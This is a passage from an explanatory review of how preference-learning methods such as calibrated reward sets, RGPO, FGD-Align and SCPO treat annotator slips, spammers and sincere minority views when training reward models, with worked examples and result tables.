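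Developers can build the set of reward models without knowing who gave which label or which groups people belong to, but they need several labels per pair to estimate how annotators split. They train one model on the observed shares, train the next on the remaining error, and readjust all the weights after each addition. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, but an approximately calibrated one can be small. The number of models needed is inversely proportional to the error the developer will accept.

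Halpern and colleagues built sets of up to eight models for four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Sets of two to four models had a lower error on new prompts than any single model that always picks a winner, and the gains tapered off at around six. This comparison somewhat favors the method, because an ordinary reward model can also predict a probability, such as 80% for the secular answer. The researchers count only which answer each model ranks higher, because they argue that later training mostly follows the ranking.

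Each model ranked 100 candidate answers to each of 50 prompts, as a check that the models differed in practice. The rankings did differ, though least for a dataset of summaries. This test was a substitute for training separate language models, and it doesn't show that people with minority views would prefer the answers they got.

The method also reproduces labeling mistakes. Suppose all annotators agree on which of two programs works, but 20% of the labels are accidental errors. The split is again 80/20, so a calibrated set gives a total weight of 0.2 to reward models that prefer the broken program. If this happens on every coding pair, the set can match the labels by including one reward model, with a weight of 0.2, that always prefers the broken program. Five equally weighted models that each get a different fifth of the pairs wrong would match the labels equally well, so calibration alone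 gives no reason to choose them over the first set.

The harm from this depends on how the developer uses the set. Halpern and colleagues suggest three ways: showing users several answers or combining them into one, choosing the model that suits the user, or picking a model at random in proportion to its weight. With random picking from the first set, one coding request in five would go to a language model trained to write broken code.

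The outlier rule described earlier treats a model that prefers broken code just like one that prefers religious answers, so it doesn't solve the problem. A better remedy is to use repeated items to measure how often annotators slip, then correct the shares before training. This would remove the 20% weight for the broken program but keep a real split like the one on the grief pair. Halpern and colleagues did not test this combination.

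### Giving contested pairs less weight

Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO) takes nearly the opposite approach. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary DPO makes the model overfit to inconsistent labels because it treats pairs that annotators disagree on the same as pairs they all agree on.

RGPO uses expectation-maximization, as Dawid-Skene and RE-PO do, to estimate each annotator's reliability and the "latent ground truth" for each pair. It then filters out pairs that still look ambiguous and, during training, gives more weight to pairs on which annotators agree. According to the abstract, the resulting models outperform those trained with widely used alternatives on alignment benchmarks.

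On the grief pair, RGPO would probably infer that the secular answer is the true one, and either drop the pair or train on it more weakly than on a unanimous pair. Dropping the pair treats both sides equally, since neither the 80 labels nor the 20 affect training. But the language model then answers grieving users based on what it learned elsewhere, and if it already tends to give secular answers, dropping the pair doesn't change that.

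The paper's plain-language summary acknowledges that some tasks are subjective and that people may apply different standards, but its method makes the model focus on examples with strong agreement. This suits pairs whose better answer can be checked. In MultiPref, one of the paper's datasets, many disagreements are about length, format or whether to refuse a request, so filtering out ambiguous pairs would remove much of the information about those choices.

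MultiPref also records how confident annotators were, and *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* compares RGPO with a version of DPO that filters labels by this confidence. The authors consider their own estimate of reliability more principled. But the two methods can have opposite effects on minority views. A devout annotator who is sure of her choice would pass a confidence filter, but might score poorly for reliability because most people chose the other answer.

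Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FGD-Align*, claim to make training robust to inconsistent labels while better preserving minority preferences. Their method converts each judgement into a range centred on 0.9 for "A is clearly better", 0.7 for "A is slightly better", 0.5 for a tie, and 0.3 and 0.1 for the equivalent judgements for B. It combines these values into one number per pair, which serves as the target probability in a modified form of DPO.

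In the combination step, the software starts from the median judgement and repeatedly recalculates a consensus, giving zero weight to annotators who are too far from it. It then ranks all annotators by closeness to this consensus and takes a weighted average, in which those in the middle of the ranking count most.

Suppose four of five people say the secular answer is clearly better and one says the religious answer is. The dissenter has no influence on the consensus and is ranked last. With the paper's settings and the usual reading of its formula, the weights for the five ranks are about 4%, 22%, 47%, 22% and 4%. The dissenter's vote therefore gets about 4% of the weight instead of 20%, and the target is 0.87, compared with 0.74 for a plain average.

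A careless click would get the same 4%, so the method protects against slips, but it does so by shrinking every isolated judgement. It also confuses weak preferences with divided ones. If five people all slightly prefer the secular answer, the target is 0.7, which makes their unanimous choice look more contested than the 4–1 split.

Pan, Yu and colleagues score models on contested pairs as one minus the average distance between the model's prediction and 0.5, whatever the actual split. For the grief pair, the correct prediction of 80% scores 0.7, while a prediction of 50% scores a perfect 1. Rewarding a model for not taking sides may be sensible when people are evenly divided, but this score doesn't measure whether the model accurately represents a view held by 20% of people.

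The method was tested on 200 pairs with high agreement and 200 with high disagreement from MultiPref. The DPO and SimPO models (SimPO is a simpler relative of DPO) started from Qwen2.5-7B and were trained on majority votes.

| Training | Accuracy where people agree | Closeness to 50% where they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 0.920 |
| DPO | 79.5% | 0.900 |
| SimPO | 89.5% | 0.597 |
| FGD-Align | 90.0% | 0.921 |

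Of the three methods, only FGD-Align made the model much more accurate on agreed pairs without making it overconfident on contested ones. But the model's score on contested pairs barely differs from the untrained model's, and its accuracy is higher than SimPO's by only one pair in 200. Its answers to contested prompts also had more varied wording, which is weak evidence that minority views survived, because the same view can be worded in different ways. The main experiments include no deliberately flipped labels and no results for subgroups.

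### Keeping the labels that contradict a global model

The filters described so far tend to remove labels that a mainstream model wouldn't predict. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) reverses this rule. Its method, SCPO, builds a separate reward model for each country. It starts from a "global" reward model trained on broad preference data and discards the country's labels that this model already predicts. The labels that remain should show what is distinctive about the country.

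It then gives each remaining label a weight of

min(1, exp((r₊ − r₋)/β))

where r₊ and r₋ are the global model's scores for the answers the annotator preferred and rejected, and β is a setting of about 1. The more strongly the global model disagrees with a label, the less the label counts.

If the global model gives the secular answer about grief an 80% chance of winning, SCPO drops all the labels for that answer and keeps those for the religious one. With β at 1, each kept label has a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The weight would be 0.82 if the global model had given the labeled answer a 45% chance, and 0.01 if it had given it a 1% chance.

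On its own, the reversed filter handles plain errors very badly, because a slip on an easy question also contradicts the global model. Suppose five of 100 labels on a factual pair are slips, and 20 of 100 labels on the grief pair are sincere religious choices. Slips make up 2.5% of the 200 labels. The filter keeps only the slips and the religious labels, which raises the slips' share to 20%. If the global model gives the correct factual answer a probability of 95%, each slip has a weight of 0.05, and the slips' share of the total weight falls to 5%, still twice their original share.

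The weighting can't distinguish a labeling mistake from a sincere but unusual view, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge that a large disagreement may reflect either. They deliberately reduce the influence of extreme preferences, so a sincere view has almost no influence if the global model assigns it a probability near zero.

They tested SCPO on PRISM ratings from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. The next table gives average accuracy across the seven countries for two starting models, OpenAssistant and the larger Tülu 3. "Contradicting pairs" are test pairs where the country's label contradicts the global model.

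| Labels used for training | OpenAssistant, all pairs | OpenAssistant, contradicting pairs | Tülu 3, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the global model) | 58.6% | 0% by definition | 62.6% |
| All of the country's labels | 62.1% | 27.4% | 62.9% |
| Reversed filter only | 46.9% | 63.0% | 39.1% |
| Weights only | 61.1% | 18.2% | 63.0% |
| Filter and weights, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% | 61.8% |

Training only on dissenting labels made both models worse than chance overall, because they learned to predict the opposite of the mainstream preference even where the country shared it. With weights and tuning, the filter did 1.3 percentage points better than ordinary training on OpenAssistant but 1.1 points worse on Tülu 3. The tuned filter also kept some labels that were in mild agreement with the global model.

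The tuned version was hardly more accurate than ordinary training on contradicting pairs. Oh and colleagues don't treat high accuracy on these pairs as a goal, since it could mean that a model has learned skewed preferences. These pairs also include the country's own labelling errors, so even a perfect model of its residents' views would get some of them wrong.

Filtering labels with the global model worked better than keeping the same number at random. Average accuracy on OpenAssistant was 63.7% with the filtered labels and 60.3% with the random ones.

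This is the only one of these studies to report its main results separately for the groups it aims to serve, and the averages hide large differences between countries. With OpenAssistant, training on all of Mexico's labels raised accuracy from 51.6% to 60.9%, but training on all of South Africa's lowered it from 64.1% to 61.8%. The figures for individual countries are uncertain because the researchers included countries with just over 20 participants and kept only 15% of participants for testing, so a country with 25 would have about four in the test group. Oh and colleagues note that treating each country as one group can hide minorities within it, and that the English data may not represent preferences in Spanish or Hebrew.

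### The methods side by side

The table applies each method's rules to the kinds of labels discussed so far. Only the last column reports what the researchers measured. The spammer always clicks the left answer, and the answers are randomly placed on the left or right.

| Method | Random slip | Spammer | Coordinated attack | Sincere minority | Data needed | Results by subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
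| Keep every label | Stays, and others dilute it | Stays unless screening catches them | Keeps its share of the labels | Keeps its share of the labels | Individual labels | Not for the comparison with majority voting |
| Majority vote | Usually loses the vote | Usually loses the vote | Loses if outnumbered | Loses if outnumbered | Several labels per item | Not for the comparison with keeping all |
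| Pairwise calibrated rewards | Counts as part of a view | Pulls splits towards 50/50 | Gets models in proportion to its share | Gets models in proportion to its share | Several labels per pair, no identities | No |
| RGPO | Loses weight, or the pair does | Low reliability | Low reliability if outnumbered | Low reliability if outnumbered | Several labels per pair, with identities | Abstract gives overall results |
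| FGD-Align | Very little weight | Little weight when far from the rest | Little weight if outnumbered | Little weight if outnumbered | Several graded judgements per pair | No |
| SCPO | Stays at low weight | About half their labels stay, at reduced weight | Stays, with less weight the more extreme it is | Stays, with less weight the more extreme it is | Each person's group and a global reward model | Yes, by country |

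No method treats an attack differently from a sincere minority of the same size that gives the same labels, as theory predicts for any method that relies on labels alone. The choice between these methods so depends partly on whether an attack or a sincere minority is more likely in the developer's data. A consistent 20% minority is probably sincere among paid contractors with verified identities, but it may not be in anonymous ratings on a topic that has suddenly become popular.

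Like NUTMEG, SCPO requires knowing which group each annotator belongs to. But it compares a group's labels with a global model instead of comparing the group's members with each other, so it can show how the group differs from the mainstream but not which members were careless.

A fairer experiment would give each method the same number of labels, including repeat labels from the same people, and then ask members of each subgroup to judge the trained models' answers. It would also add known labeling mistakes, as in the test proposed earlier for methods that resist flipped labels. None of these studies combined all the steps.

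### The case for a single filtered target

Developers have practical reasons to prefer a single reward model trained on cleaned labels. Training a calibrated set costs more with each reward model added, and using each one to train a separate language model multiplies the work again. Each language model also needs its own safety tests, and a company that finds a dangerous answer can correct it more easily in one model than in several.

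Training toward a single target also avoids preserving noise, a concern Ghafouri and colleagues raise about methods that represent diverse views. If 20% of the labels are random clicks, a method that reproduces that share makes the model worse.

Safety is the strongest reason not to calibrate a model, that is, not to match how often it gives each kind of answer to the share of raters who prefer it. Some sincere preferences should not influence what a model does, however many people hold them. One response in the study by Ali and colleagues describes torturing a man who killed a child. If a fifth of raters liked it, few developers would want one answer in five to read that way. Halpern and colleagues accept that calibration may be inappropriate for highly contested or sensitive issues, where a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

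However, filtering by agreement is a poor way to enforce a safety limit, because it removes whichever side is smaller. In the DICES data, for instance, a majority filter would discard the ratings of anyone who, like the in-house experts, saw a danger that most of the crowd missed. An explicit rule against helping with violence works whether 5% or 95% of annotators prefer the violent answer, and it doesn't affect the grief pair. It also has to be written down, so people outside the company can object to it, whereas an annotator who loses influence through a low reliability score may never find out.

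Cost is a weaker objection than it seems, because a developer can stop discarding dissent without needing eight models. Averaging ratings is no more expensive than taking a vote, and in the toxicity experiment it worked nearly as well as keeping everything. But a single model trained on averages can still give the majority's answer almost every time, so averaging helps most when the views lie on a scale and a compromise makes sense. A secular and a religious answer, for example, may have no average that both groups would want.

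A single model could still serve both devout and secular users by asking whether the user would find religious comfort helpful. Annotators could prefer such an answer only if they were shown one. Developers could try to produce one by combining several models' answers, as Halpern and colleagues suggest, and then ask devout and secular annotators separately whether they accept the result.
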